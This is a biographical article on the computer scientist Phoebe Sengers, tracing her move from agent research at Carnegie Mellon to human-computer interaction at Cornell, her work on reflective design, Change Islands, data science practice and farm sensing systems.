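# Phoebe Sengers: a professional biography, from Carnegie Mellon's Oz Project to Cornell

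## Career, posts and the fields they join

Phoebe Sengers is an American computer scientist and scholar of technology and culture who has taught at Cornell University since 2001. Sengers holds a joint professorship there in Information Science and in Science & Technology Studies, and works on the assumptions about people and society that designers build into computer systems, often without noticing. This work includes building systems that start from different assumptions, as well as fieldwork and history, such as a long study of Change Islands, a fishing community in Newfoundland.

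Sengers began in artificial intelligence (AI), building agents as a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. These are programs that represent a whole creature or character and act without step-by-step human control. Colleagues now count Sengers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies and designs how people use and experience computers. Sengers' dissertation already addressed that experience. It treated an agent as a form of communication between its designer and an audience, so the agent's success depended partly on how people watching it interpreted it. That concern fit better in HCI than in AI.

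The second half of the Cornell title, science and technology studies (STS), is the study of how science and technology shape society and are shaped by it. An HCI researcher might build a thermostat and watch a household use it, while an STS scholar might ask how people came to expect a house to stay at one temperature all year. Sengers does both kinds of work. She was a member of the Intel Science and Technology Center for Social Computing, a research center spread over several universities. The center's profile, *Phoebe Sengers*, described her as "a computer scientist and a cultural theorist" working primarily in HCI and the cultural studies of technology.

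### Degrees and posts

Sengers graduated in computer science from Johns Hopkins University in 1990, with a minor in German. In the doctoral dissertation *Anti-Boxology*, Sengers (1998) thanks Simon Kasif for guidance through a rigorous, theoretical undergraduate program, and Fritz Gutbrodt for help with the first inklings of how the humanities and technology might go together. Carnegie Mellon awarded Sengers the PhD in 1998.

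Sengers next went to Germany, first as a Fulbright scholar at the ZKM Center for Art and Media in Karlsruhe and then to the German National Research Center for Information Technology (GMD). GMD was a state-funded computing laboratory that later merged into the Fraunhofer Society, Germany's large organization for applied research. Sengers's post there was in a media arts group within the Institute for Media Communication, so the job involved working near artists even at a computing laboratory.

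Sengers joined Cornell in 2001 as an assistant professor in both Information Science and STS and became an associate professor in 2008. Sengers reduced the appointment to half-time in 2020 and became a full professor, still half-time, in 2022. During this time Sengers also received a CAREER award, the US National Science Foundation's grant for early-career faculty, and led the Cornell branch of the Intel center. Sengers directs Cornell's Culturally Embedded Computing group and is affiliated with the computer science department, the Cornell Institute for Digital Agriculture and the Atkinson Center for Sustainability.

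The CSAuthors database lists at least 84 papers by Phoebe Sengers between 1996 and 2024. This is probably an undercount, because the database indexes computing papers and she also writes for humanities journals.

### How the doctorate came about

Sengers designed her own doctoral program. The title page of her dissertation, *Anti-Boxology*, lists both the Computer Science Department and the Program in Literary and Cultural Theory, and both had to accept the arrangement.

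Six people sat on a committee for the program itself: Merrick Furst, Ronald Judy, Paul Hopper, Nancy Spivey, Kris Straub and Dave Touretzky. Sengers calls them brave because nobody could yet tell whether the research direction would produce results. Judy did most of the work of getting the program through the English department, and Sengers credits his close attention to its structure with preventing a good deal of trouble later.

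Four other people served on the dissertation committee. Joseph Bates chaired it and advised Sengers, who worked within the Oz Project, the Carnegie Mellon group on believable agents, meaning agents built to seem alive to an audience, as a character in a film does. Camilla Griggers, the other advisor, pressed Sengers to strengthen the theory. Jill Fain Lehman held views on AI very different from Sengers' own. Simon Penny, an artist who builds robots, was serving on a doctoral committee for the first time and often met Sengers to discuss anything from small technical details to contemporary politics.

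All this comes from the acknowledgements, where a new graduate has every reason to be generous, and Sengers does not say what the English department objected to, if it objected at all. Even so, she writes that Bates supported the attempt to combine AI with cultural studies for years, although parts of it seemed to him "incomprehensible or even bizarre". Sengers also reports that humanists distrusted AI partly because so much of its money came from the military and big business, but the Office of Naval Research helped pay for her own dissertation, alongside a National Science Foundation fellowship.

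### What the humanities side had to offer

The cultural studies of science, the field that Sengers set out to join to AI, grew out of literary criticism. Literary scholars once studied only acknowledged great works, but then found that their methods also worked on dime novels, and after that on film, advertising, law and eventually science. Critics in this field read a science somewhat like a novel, looking for the metaphors and unstated beliefs that hold it together and asking where in the surrounding culture they come from. Sengers often shortens the field's name to "science studies", and it overlaps heavily with STS.

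Its relations with working scientists were bad in the 1990s. In the quarrel that both sides came to call the Science Wars, scientists accused cultural critics of not believing in reality, and critics accused scientists of passing off their own values as eternal truth. Within AI, Patrick Hayes, Kenneth Ford and Neil Agnew published a satire in *AI Magazine* in 1994 about two careless nannies who endanger a pair of healthy babies, Science and Representation. One nanny stood for science studies and the other for situated action, the view that an agent's behavior makes sense only in relation to its surroundings. Sengers objects that the satire misdescribes science studies, which is mostly agnostic about the ultimate nature of reality. Sengers was not neutral in the dispute, and had also met hostility from a cultural theorist who, on being introduced, asked how it felt to be an instrument of global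 capital in replacing workers with machines. Sengers asked in return how it felt to train the next generation of happy consumers.

Sengers saw a practical problem behind the bad manners. Cultural critics had noticed real gaps in AI, but they wrote in language that AI researchers could not use, often without knowing what programmers do every day. In *Practices for a Machine Culture*, an essay for a humanities journal, Sengers (1999) blames both sides equally. Computer scientists learn what they can build, but not whether they should build it or what happens to it afterward. Cultural critics understand how technology and culture affect each other, but they tend to criticize and seldom produce a new way of working. Solving the problem would take someone who did both technical work and cultural criticism.

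### Agre's critical technical practice

Philip Agre had already tried to examine the assumptions behind his technical work and use what he found to build differently. He called this approach critical technical practice. It grew out of his time in AI, where he took a PhD at MIT in 1988, became convinced that the field was stuck, and read philosophy and anthropology to find out why. He later left computing for the social sciences.

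The reasoning starts from a claim about history. AI research programs inherit philosophical ideas and try to make them run on a computer. If the philosophy contains a hidden tension, the program will sooner or later hit an obstacle that more engineering does not remove. Agre's advice is to treat such an obstacle as a clue to the philosophy. Sengers condenses the method of Agre's 1997 book, *Computation and Human Experience*, into three steps:

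1. Find a metaphor that underlies a technical field. Early AI, for example, pictured intelligence as a mind without a body, which solves problems by reasoning over symbols.
2. Think of the opposite metaphor. Here it would be an agent for which having a body is fundamental.
3. Build technology on the opposite metaphor. The result will have new limits as well as new possibilities.

The third step requires only that the reversed metaphor lead to machines that people overlooked under the old one, not that it be truer. The steps also leave a lot to judgment, since a field has many metaphors and most metaphors have more than one opposite. Sengers illustrates the third step with the robots of Rodney Brooks, which react to their surroundings through loosely coupled control systems. Brooks published that design in 1986, more than a decade before Agre's book, so the example shows that a reversal can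 be fruitful, but not that anyone arrived at one by following the steps.

Agre and David Chapman, a fellow student, worked on Pengi, a program that played a video game by improvising from moment to moment instead of planning ahead. They meant it as an alternative to the standard view of action. But Pengi had a view of its world from above and no body in it, much like the programs it was supposed to replace, and it constantly had to work out which objects on the screen deserved attention. Agre gave up hope of starting over from scratch. He came to think of critical technical practice as a cycle of building, running into trouble, working out what the trouble reveals about the underlying ideas, and building again.

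Sengers also names Terry Winograd, a prominent AI researcher, and the economist Fernando Flores as predecessors. They showed her how to turn a limitation into a strength. They had concluded that computers would always be rigid and literal, so they built a system for tracking who at work had promised what to whom, a task where rigidity helps. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman gave her the idea of replacing one culture's metaphor with another's. Suchman argued that AI's notion of planning rested on Western ideas such as route planning, and she drew on Micronesian practice for an alternative in which people work out what to do on the spot. Chapman gave Sengers a defense of papers that offer AI a new way of thinking without a theorem or an experiment. She also drew on the cognitive scientist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who argued that a science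 of the mind should fit the experience of having one.

Of these people, only Winograd, Chapman and Agre had worked as AI researchers, and according to Sengers, Winograd eventually rejected AI altogether. AI researchers who accepted Winograd and Flores's argument had to choose between that philosophy and their work, and Sengers was not surprised that most kept working in AI. Agre's method was appealing because researchers could use it without making that choice.

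### From AI toward HCI

The three steps are not specific to AI, a conclusion Sengers reached before arriving at Cornell. In the 1999 essay, Sengers complains that computer scientists treat the computer as a sealed box with culture on the outside, and makes one major exception, for HCI, in a footnote. Sengers adds, however, that the socially interesting parts of HCI stay within the specialty, so its existence gives everyone else in computing a reason to think about other things.

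Toward the end of the essay, Sengers argues that critical technical practice need not stay within AI, and cites work in HCI as evidence. Kristina Höök had been developing ways to evaluate a system by the pleasure people take in it instead of by its efficiency. Chris Dodge had built "The Bed", in which a pillow warms when a distant partner is present and vibrates with that person's heartbeat. The journal assigned the essay to its 1999 volume, but the published version is dated December 2000, and Sengers signed it from GMD. The essay therefore appeared at about the time Sengers moved to Cornell.

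In *Culturally Embedded Computing* (2004), Sengers, Kaye and colleagues wrote that mainstream HCI generally aims for a product that succeeds regardless of its cultural, social or historical context. Their group at Cornell started from that context instead, asking why people want a product to work in a certain way. This applied Agre's first step to the assumptions behind a product rather than the metaphor behind a research field.

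### The honors of 2023

Two honors from 2023 recognize Sengers as an HCI researcher. SIGCHI (2023), the international society for HCI researchers and practitioners, elected Sengers to its Academy as one of eight new members. ACM (2024), the Association for Computing Machinery and SIGCHI's parent body, named Sengers one of 68 new Fellows in its 2023 class, announced on January 24, 2024, "for contributions to critically-informed human-computer interaction and design". Only three of the 68 citations mention HCI by name. The class also included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, honored for their work on neural networks, a branch of AI very different from the one in which Sengers trained.

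The ACM citation is a single line. SIGCHI goes into more detail and credits Sengers with work on:

- reflective design, which means designing systems so that designers and users notice and question the assumptions built into them
- ambiguity, emotion and design probes
- autobiographical design
- a paper on the three paradigms of HCI, which helped open space for a different kind of research
- sustainability, where Sengers helped turn attention from the consumption of individual users toward larger systems and political responses.

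SIGCHI's introduction of Sengers mentions neither the early agents nor AI. SIGCHI honors work in HCI, so the omission is weak evidence of how good the agent research was. The praise is not an independent assessment either, since SIGCHI thanks the nominators for supplying text for these introductions. It is better evidence of what Sengers' peers in HCI had come to value.

They had come to value something close to Agre's method. In SIGCHI's description, Sengers looks at the values designers bring to a technology, asks which relevant values they have left out and could substitute, and uses design to imagine the alternative. The old name, "critical technical practice", is also still in use. *Phoebe Sengers* lists a 2024 paper from CHI, the main HCI conference, on the societal impact of computer networking research, subtitled "A Critical Technical Practice Approach".

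## Germany and early Cornell: systems tried with people

Sengers left Carnegie Mellon with a theory about how audiences understand agents and a system based on it, the Expressivator, for building agents whose behavior viewers can read as a story. Sengers had not run a user study of the Expressivator. Over the next ten years, Sengers moved from AI to HCI and worked mostly on systems that people tried, first in Germany and then at Cornell.

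### The argument for looking beyond AI

In the 1999 essay *Practices for a Machine Culture*, Sengers used the term "cultural informatics" for the larger project of studying how computing research relates to the culture around it and using what one learns to change the technology. This definition doesn't require the technology to involve agents or any other AI. Sengers also hoped for "poetic technology", which would enrich life by inspiring wonder rather than saving time.

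The field of AI still seemed fairly welcoming. Sengers and Michael Mateas, who made art out of AI programs, edited the papers from a symposium on narrative intelligence, which the main American AI association held on Cape Cod in November 1999. Participants moved easily from the details of story-generating programs to whether such programs reinforce an ideology. *Terminal Time*, which Mateas made with two media artists, generated historical documentaries slanted to suit the audience's answers.

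Sengers left the symposium on narrative thinking that critical technical practice had entered the mainstream of AI. But the attendees were hardly a fair sample of AI researchers, and a page later Sengers says that such work generally goes on "under-the-table". Computing researchers form communities around technical applications, so people who shared a critical approach had no obvious place to meet. Sengers thought they would probably need their own conferences and journals.

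Sengers' publications soon shifted from AI to HCI. In the CSAuthors list, *Phoebe Sengers*, the conference papers up to 1999 all come from AI meetings. The next ones, from 2002 and 2003, come from two HCI conferences, Designing Interactive Systems and CHI. A German AI journal still carried an article on Sengers' European project in 2004. The list doesn't explain the shift, but the essay suggests a reason. If an agent's success depends on how people interpret it, someone has to study those interpretations, and HCI researchers had methods for that.

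Kristina Höök, whose evaluation work Sengers had praised in the essay, was learning how hard evaluation could be. Her study tested Agneta & Frida, a system that put a cartoon mother and daughter on the computer desktop, where they joked about the web pages the user was visiting. *User-Centred Design and Evaluation of Affective Interfaces* (Höök 2004) describes how 20 people browsed with the characters and 20 without them, while the researchers counted smiles, timed the sessions and gave out questionnaires. The measures conflicted. One man smiled 7.5 times every ten minutes and stayed longer than average, but rated the characters' comments 3 out of 7. The participant who smiled least left early but rated them 6. Höök concluded that such counts could not replace asking people how they had understood the experience, and planned the next study accordingly.

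### The Influencing Machine

The next study was of the Influencing Machine, an installation by Sengers. After the Fulbright at ZKM, Sengers worked at GMD on SAFIRA, a European Union project on programs that respond to emotion in real time. Sengers built the installation with Rainer Liesendahl, Werner Magar and Christoph Seibert, and Höök and Gerd Andersson evaluated it. Its name echoes a psychoanalytic paper by Viktor Tausk about patients who believed that a machine was controlling them.

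The installation was a response to affective computing, the attempt to make computers recognize and handle human emotion. Researchers in that field usually sort emotions into types, measure signs of them such as pulse or facial movement, and treat the result as data. Sengers' team called this an "informatics" of affect. In *The Enigmatics of Affect* (2002), they proposed an "enigmatics" instead, in which a computer could give people an emotional experience to puzzle over without first reducing emotion to data.

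Visitors entered a small room where childlike scribbles built up and faded on a wall. Art postcards lay around the room, and a wooden mailbox stood on a table. When someone posted a card, the drawing changed in speed, color or form, and in the later version unusual sounds played. A program tracked 11 pairs of opposite emotions, such as happy and sad. Each card's barcode changed the balance among these emotions, which determined what the program drew and how.

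So the Influencing Machine contained the sort of formal model that its makers criticized, but they used it differently. The program was not designed to detect what visitors felt, and the team made the drawings hard to interpret so that visitors would have to decide for themselves whether a machine could be emotional.

This complicated the evaluation. People could influence the machine but not control it, so some frustration was intended, and Höök had to distinguish it from frustration caused by bad design. The solution was to ask first whether people could follow what went in and what came out, and only then whether the installation provoked the intended thoughts.

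Höök and Andersson began with 12 people in six groups, who stayed about 20 minutes on average. Most started out curious and became frustrated. They could not connect the cards with the drawings, which some found slow and simple, and the barcode reader beeped whenever they posted a card, which spoiled the idea that they were communicating with something half alive. Sengers' team sped up the drawings, replaced the beep with a sound system and added a display showing the level of each emotion. The team had been reluctant to reveal these levels, but the display let visitors question whether a drawing really looked like the emotion it was supposed to express.

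In the second study, nine groups tried the new version and stayed about twice as long on average. Seven of the nine invented theories and tested them, for example by posting only dark cards. These groups seemed to have more fun, though most eventually became frustrated too. The team had changed several things at once and recruited new people, so the longer visits do not show which change helped. The evidence for the display is somewhat better, since groups that saw it understood more easily that the machine was expressing emotions.

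One group was a married couple and a friend. The husband believed that the cards affected the drawings, and his wife insisted that the machine was random. She noticed a computer under the table and asked whether it was connected, apparently reasoning that if it was, the machine was only a computer that nobody could influence. Sengers wanted this kind of discussion. But Sengers and her colleagues report that the wife also belittled every suggestion her husband made, although he was on the right track, while the friend tried to stay neutral. The designers found this more interesting than the machine and began to think about devices that would draw out the relationships among people who already knew each other.

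### The Culturally Embedded Computing group

By then Sengers was at Cornell, where the Culturally Embedded Computing group grew out of collaborations in the Information Science program. Joseph Kaye was a graduate student working on intimate communication at a distance. Kirsten Boehner was a doctoral student in Cornell's HCI group, and Geri Gay, a professor, directed the HCI laboratory. Jeremiah Fairbank had trained in architecture, Susan Wyche was studying for a master's degree in design, and Yevgeniy Medynskiy was an undergraduate.

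In their 2004 paper, Sengers and colleagues compare computing to a world without architects, where engineers build sound buildings that have little to do with the lives of the people inside. They feared the same result from ubiquitous computing, which moves computers off the desk and into everyday rooms and objects. So they built some things mainly for people to think with, even if those things had little practical use.

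This is the basis of reflective design, the subject of a 2005 paper. For one of the group's projects, Cultural Switches, six people at Cornell made switches out of craft supplies and then talked about their choices. One made a switch for the weather, and the conversation turned to what would happen if everyone in Ithaca had one. The researchers wanted to know whether making the switches had got people thinking about design, not whether the switches were any good. They found that open questions such as "Tell us what you did" worked better than detailed ones.

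Miro, another of the five projects in the paper, drew on the lesson of the quarreling couple. The group projected an animated version of a Joan Miró painting in a common space of the Information Science building, where about 30 people worked. The picture changed in response to noise levels and a computer survey about how people felt, starting from a baseline taken from emotion journals that participants had kept for a week. One viewer saw a moving red streak as a tear in the office's public face. But most people wanted to know exactly what caused each change, and kept asking the researchers for the right interpretation. Those who treated the display as art were comfortable with it, while those who treated it as a source of information were somewhat frustrated.

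Wyche's project involved no computing. Wyche interviewed 18 people aged 65 or older about how they cleaned their homes, then designed three spray bottles, one of which counted calories. One woman, who lifted her couch with one hand to clean under it, had said she preferred housework to the gym. The group presented the bottles as part of a critique of consumer culture. S.C. Johnson, which makes household cleaning products, was one of the paper's funders.

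### Letting users interpret

The work on emotion had meanwhile led to a more general claim. Rosalind Picard, whose book gave affective computing its name, had explained the communication of emotion with a model from information theory, in which a sender encodes a message and a receiver decodes it. In *Experience as Interpretation* (2004), Sengers, Boehner and colleagues preferred theories in which people work out the meaning together. On that view, a computer can show people what it has sensed and inferred and let them take part in the inference, without having to identify and report an emotion correctly.

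Designers then give up some control, because they can suggest an interpretation but not guarantee one. Sengers and Bill Gaver, a London designer who had also worked on the 2004 paper, therefore argued in *Staying Open to Interpretation* (2006) that a system could rightly have several meanings at once, even competing ones, and that researchers should design and evaluate with this in mind. HCI researchers had usually assumed that a system should have one correct meaning, which the designer knows and the user has to learn.

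Their groups tried this out with the Home Health Horoscope, a system that ran for about three months in a London house, as Gaver, Sengers and colleagues reported in *Enhancing Ubiquitous Computing with User Interpretation* (2007). A woman the researchers call F ran the household of usually about six people, which included her husband Z and a changing set of grown children, partners and lodgers. Over eighteen months of visits, the researchers chose nine places for sensors, based largely on F's stories. They chose the cleaning cupboard because F said she cleaned every day unless she was depressed or the house was in chaos, and the kitchen door because people tended to shut it when they wanted privacy.

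Every day the system compared the latest readings with the weekly average. About 50 rules turned the differences into scores for qualities such as "busy" or "private". If the kitchen door had stayed shut longer than usual, for example, the score for privacy went up. The system took the two scores that had changed most, picked a matching sentence for each from a collection of real horoscopes, and printed them on a strip of paper at 8:30 a.m. Horoscopes suited the experiment because they sound definite but are vague, and many people read them without believing them. The researchers did not tell the family that horoscopes were coming.

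F read the strips every day until the end. The others decided early on that the horoscopes were meant for her, and the younger residents looked at them only occasionally. Z could not see how they related to anything that happened in the house, and wondered whether the sensor boxes were empty. The family briefly suspected the researchers of spying on one of the children. F took the advice once. She was about to telephone her solicitor about a slow house purchase when she read that "thinking before you speak and act will keep you out of trouble", so she said little, and credited the horoscope when the sale went through.

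More often she argued with it. When a printout implied that she was too busy, she objected that she liked being busy. A visiting friend agreed with the printout and told her, "You run around like a blue arsed fly". Gaver and colleagues count this as a success. The household broadly accepted the system's picture of how active they were but not its conclusions about how they felt, and they talked about their wellbeing in the process.

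The case is weaker than it sounds, because people see themselves in horoscopes anyway. The researchers were testing whether crude sensor data can support a compelling system if people supply the meaning, but they studied one household and did not compare the system's horoscopes with ones printed at random. F might have argued just as much with random horoscopes. A researcher also visited every week, usually for more than an hour, to change the batteries and talk with the family about the system, so some of the family's interest may have been in the visitors.

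### Can such a system fail?

It is hard to see what would count as failure if a user's rejection of a system's advice is a sign that the system works. Höök admitted that anecdotes, tiny samples and informal chats "may sound like a to-do list for bad evaluation", but argued that the studies were meant to improve a particular design. Höök added that averaging people into a "normal" user would have removed the differences in interpretation that the designers needed to hear about.

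This is a good defense of the Influencing Machine, whose first version failed for reasons the team could identify and mostly fix. It works less well for the Horoscope, where the researchers made a claim about a whole approach to sensing in the home. Even an ambiguous system can bore people, and the lukewarm response of F's younger housemates counts against the Horoscope by its makers' own standard. Gaver's group later built a second version, the Home Health Monitor, and called it a failure.

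Gaver also argued in *Cultural Commentators for Polyphonic Assessment* that it was no longer enough to check whether people could do a task easily and efficiently. Designers also needed to know how a system affected people emotionally, socially and culturally. For the Horoscope, the researchers hired a documentary filmmaker, told him nothing about the system or their intentions, and asked him to be as critical as he thought right. This gave them an account from someone with no stake in the result, but they could not tell from it whether the sensors mattered.

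In *The Three Paradigms of HCI* (2007), Steve Harrison, Deborah Tatar and Sengers offered a reason why people in HCI disagreed so much about evaluation. They described an older tradition of fitting machines to people, as in cockpit design, and another that treats interaction as information exchange between a mind and a computer. The newer work, including Sengers' own, starts from how people make meaning in a particular situation. Speed and error rates are sensible measures for a cockpit but of little use for evaluating Miro. The disagreement continued, and in *Double Binds and Double Blinds* (2015), Khovanskaya, Baumer and Sengers were still examining the tactics that critical researchers used to make their evaluations fit into HCI.

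### AI again

Sengers continued to work on AI. The 2004 paper on interpretation, which Mateas also worked on, suggested that an AI program could be an "alien presence" in people's lives, whose odd readings of their behavior might make them see that behavior in a new way. The Horoscope was a modest example of such a program. In 2008 Lucian Leahu, Sengers and Mateas addressed AI directly in *Interactionist AI and the Promise of Ubicomp*, a paper for the main conference on ubiquitous computing.

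Researchers in interactionist AI look for intelligence in how an agent interacts with its surroundings, as Agre and Chapman did with their game-playing program Pengi. Leahu, Sengers and Mateas pointed out that people who put sensors in homes had run into an old problem of AI, because their programs had to respond sensibly to a world with too much human meaning in it for anyone to write down. AI researchers had already tried several ways around this problem, and the three authors offered them to builders of ubiquitous computing systems, who needed to put computers in the world without trying to represent all of it inside them.

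## Fieldwork and history: islands, data science and farms

In 2008, the National Science Foundation gave Cornell $150,000 for a three-year study of how broadband arrived on Change Islands. For the Influencing Machine and the Horoscope, Sengers and colleagues had built a system and then watched people use it. On Change Islands, the researchers studied how a technology that was coming anyway fit the place. From about this time, Sengers relied mainly on observation and archives for evidence. The interest in history was slightly older, since the CSAuthors list, *Phoebe Sengers*, includes a 2006 paper called "Historical Analysis: Using the Past to Design the Future".

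### Change Islands

According to the community's website, about 150 people live in Change Islands, on two of three small islands off the northeast coast of Newfoundland. A provincial ferry connects the islands to the rest of the province.

According to the grant description, designers of information technology tend to assume that users rely on mass-produced consumer goods and live at some distance from the natural environment. Change Islanders were working-class people who lived partly off what they caught and grew, so they were less tied to that way of life. Studying the arrival of broadband there could show which features of everyday technology depend on the designers' assumption. This resembles the first step of Agre's critical technical practice, finding a hidden idea, except that the researcher finds it by going somewhere it doesn't hold. The project was also supposed to produce a casebook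 of more sustainable designs.

The grant ended in August 2011, and that year Sengers published a magazine article, "What I Learned on Change Islands", on information technology and the pace of life. The work continued, and the Intel center's profile, *Phoebe Sengers*, describes it as a "long-term design-ethnographic and historical study". Ethnography means learning how people live by spending time among them. The historical part covered the decades after Newfoundland joined Canada in 1949.

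The new provincial government wanted an industrial economy and set out to move people from isolated fishing villages to larger settlements, where roads and services were easier to provide. Some Change Islanders moved, but the village as a whole resisted and demanded modern services where it was. Sengers told three stories from this history in a lecture. Estrid Sørensen, of the RUSTlab research group in Bochum, Germany, retold them in *Comment on Phoebe Sengers' lecture "Time on the Edge of Infrastructure"*.

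The first is about an electric fish-drying plant that islanders ran as a cooperative and whose design suited local conditions. Islanders had always worked hard in summer, when the sea was open, and much less in winter, when it froze. The province wanted a private owner and steady hours by the clock. It withdrew its support, and the plant closed.

The second concerns an old telegram in which the islanders complained to the provincial government that other places were getting roads, electricity and telephones while they got nothing. Electricity eventually came, and people celebrated it as the arrival of the future. But the bills came every month, while most of the islanders' income still came during the fishing season, which made it harder for them to get by.

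The ferry had a similar effect. Before it ran, ice could cut the islands off for long periods, so people had to supply their own food and medical care. Afterward, medical staff visited on a regular schedule, and patients had to make appointments.

In each story, a service came with a timetable. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star had said that people notice infrastructure only when it breaks. In Sørensen's reading, Sengers adds that people at the edge of a network notice it even when it works, because it was designed for a different rhythm of life.

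A single village is enough to show that this can happen and that a working power line or ferry doesn't mean the same thing everywhere, but not how common the problem is. Finding that out would require comparing Change Islands with villages that moved, or with places where seasonal workers coped well with monthly bills. On the fish plant, Sørensen writes that the government would not risk letting a cooperative succeed, but a plant can lose its subsidy for more ordinary reasons, and a summary of a lecture is not enough to rule them out.

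Sørensen, writing in 2021 or later, was still waiting for Sengers to publish the ethnography, and no book on Change Islands seems to have appeared since.

### Sustainability without persuasion

Change Islands was part of a larger effort in sustainable HCI, the study of how the design and use of computers affect the environment. CSAuthors lists 13 titles by Sengers on sustainability between 2007 and 2014. One of them, "Mapping the Landscape of Sustainable HCI" (2010), surveyed the young field.

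Two years later, "Sustainably Unpersuaded: How Persuasion Narrows Our Vision of Sustainability" criticized persuasive technology, meaning systems designed to change what people do. A typical example would be a display that shows a household how much electricity it is using and nudges it to use less. As the subtitle suggests, this approach is too narrow. The display treats consumption as a series of choices by the people in the house, and leaves out whether the landlord insulated the walls and how the power company generates electricity. SIGCHI later praised this shift toward larger systems.

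Persuasion still has some merit, because a designer can change a display this year and measure the result, which is rarely possible with a housing market. The criticism is strongest against a field that builds little besides persuasive technology. The titles of Sengers' later papers suggest other subjects to study, such as how families who had chosen to live simply used technology, the topic of a 2013 paper.

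Sengers also used history to study work and politics, including in research with Vera Khovanskaya on how American labor organizers used data and how old union tactics might help people who work through online platforms. In 2019 and 2023, Sengers took part in conference sessions on how historical research could contribute to HCI and the study of computer-supported cooperative work.

### Deciding that a system works

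The Horoscope's makers, who counted a user's objections as a good sign, had struggled with the question of when a system has succeeded. The question came up again in Sengers's research with Samir Passi on data science, the work of drawing predictions and other results from large collections of data. This is the closest she has come since the 1990s to studying AI techniques in use, though her subject was now the people who build the systems.

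Passi and Sengers first studied people learning data science in classrooms and training workshops. They presented their early findings at a 2016 workshop and posted the paper, *From What I see, this makes sense*, online five years later (Passi and Sengers, 2021). It reports that learners worked out what a result meant by going back and forth between the result, the data, the code, their assumptions and what they already knew. The human and technical parts of this work were very hard, and sometimes impossible, to separate. Such checking can catch a mistake, but it can also let a wrong result through because it looks familiar.

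The next study, *Making data science systems work* (Passi and Sengers, 2020), draws on six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. Two of Passi's papers with other co-authors describe what is probably the same fieldwork, at a multi-billion-dollar American e-commerce and media company. According to *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), the researcher worked there as a data scientist from June to November 2017, led two projects, conducted more than 50 interviews and took over 400 pages of notes. According to *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2020), the team had eight to eleven members, counting Passi, and one of its projects was to predict which customers would leave.

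One might expect a team to build a system and then test whether it works. Passi and Sengers found that people in the company were still negotiating what "working" meant while they built. Three things shaped the answer:

- **Existing technology.** People judged a new system against the ones they already had.
- **Problems along the way.** Each time the team got around an obstacle, its idea of what the system should do shifted a little.
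- **Business goals.** What the business wanted and what the data scientists considered good work did not always match, and the balance between them affected the result.

Suppose a team sets out to predict which customers will cancel a subscription. If the records don't show when people cancelled, the team might predict who will stop logging in instead. If the old method was a salesperson's hunch, a mediocre model may look good by comparison. A manager may prefer a less accurate model if its predictions come with reasons the sales staff can act on. By the end, the team may judge that the system works, but by a standard nobody had in mind at the start.

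This example is invented, but it shows why an outsider can't learn from an accuracy score alone what a company has decided to count as success. Passi and Sengers therefore advise critics of data science to look at the organization, the outside platforms a system depends on, and what its builders imagine it could do.

As a working data scientist on the team, Passi could hear arguments that a visitor would miss, but also had a stake in the projects and less distance from colleagues. Six months of fieldwork in one firm can show that such negotiations happen and how they go, but not how often they make a system worse or whether a hospital or a bank would settle them in the same way. The article also came out in July 2020, before chatbots built on large language models became common at work.

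### Building for farms

Sengers again joined a project that was building something when she took up digital agriculture, the use of sensors, networks and data analysis to run farms. Gloire Rubambiza and Hakim Weatherspoon, networking researchers at Cornell, were developing the Software-Defined Farm, a system meant to collect data from otherwise incompatible devices. The system kept the data on the farm so that it could run during an internet outage, and it let the farmer send copies to any cloud company. The sensors could transmit over unused television frequencies where ordinary connections were poor.

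Rubambiza, Sengers and Weatherspoon (2022) name critical technical practice as their method in *Seamless Visions, Seamful Realities*. Agre had wanted the same person to build and to reflect, and Rubambiza came closest to doing both on this project, helping to deploy the equipment over 24 months and writing a diary entry about the work every two weeks for a year. Sengers had built the Expressivator herself, but here she was an observer, following the project's meetings for eight months with three other social scientists.

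The researchers had expected to study how developers think about the effects of their technology on society, but the diary was mostly about trouble with equipment. Sensor wires would not stay screwed into circuit boards. A small computer lacked the software it needed, so the team had to buy a newer model. When a sensor hub in a greenhouse failed to connect, nobody could tell whether the radio signal was too weak or the cold had drained a battery.

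Some of the worst delays had little to do with computing. The team went to an orchard to fetch light sensors and found the plot under two feet of hardened snow. They dug for 20 minutes, gave up, and came back days later with snow shovels. The greenhouse where the sensors were going turned out to have no working outlets. A shipment of antennas went back to Toronto because nobody had realized that import duty was due, which delayed the project by almost three months.

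Rubambiza also interviewed six other people who were building on the same experimental code from Microsoft, five researchers and a farmer with technical experience. They had similar problems and hopes. All of them imagined that farmers would eventually install a few sensors, go home and look at the data. Rubambiza and colleagues call this a vision of "seamless" technology. A seam is a place where two parts of a system don't fit and somebody has to do extra work to join them. They wanted to know how people who spent their days dealing with seams could still believe that farmers would not have to.

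Part of the answer is that researchers don't write about lost parcels or bad screws in their papers. Such work seems incidental, and they forget how much of it they did. They also don't notice how much a university does for them. Cornell supplied electricians, carpenters and software licenses, and spare parts arrive quickly in a college town. A small farm far from a repair shop has none of this. Most of the researchers also knew little about farming, and talked about designing "for farmers" as if managers, hired workers and equipment companies all wanted the same thing.

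The farmer in the study was more skeptical, saying that vendors wanted thousands of dollars for a weather station and that someone growing corn or soybeans could not put ten of them around a farm. The farmer added that some of the neighbors still farmed as if it were 1950. Another interviewee thought one farm's new radio equipment might jam a neighbor's older devices, but considered this "more of a social problem than a real problem".

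When Rubambiza invited questions before an interview began, people often warned that their systems weren't running yet, apparently because they doubted they could say much about effects on society. Yet they readily named possible effects, such as saved time or steadier crop prices. Waiting for a working system before considering such effects is risky, because by the time it runs smoothly its builders have already made many of the choices that matter. If companies are left to solve the remaining problems, they may do so by locking farmers in to one brand, which the Cornell project was trying to avoid. Large farms with their own technical staff would cope better than small ones.

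The paper therefore recommends letting farmers modify and repair their equipment, recording the tedious work that goes into a prototype, and bringing farmers and rural students into the research. These ideas have a precedent in American farmers and their cooperatives, who often built their own telephone lines, power lines and roads when companies would not, much as Change Islanders had run their own fish plant.

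The study is good evidence of how a group of developers came to overlook certain problems, partly because the diary recorded those problems as they happened. It is weaker evidence about farms, because the team worked on university land, found its interviewees through workshops that Microsoft organized, and received some of its funding from the company. Rubambiza and colleagues accept that companies may fix many of the seams before any farmer encounters them.

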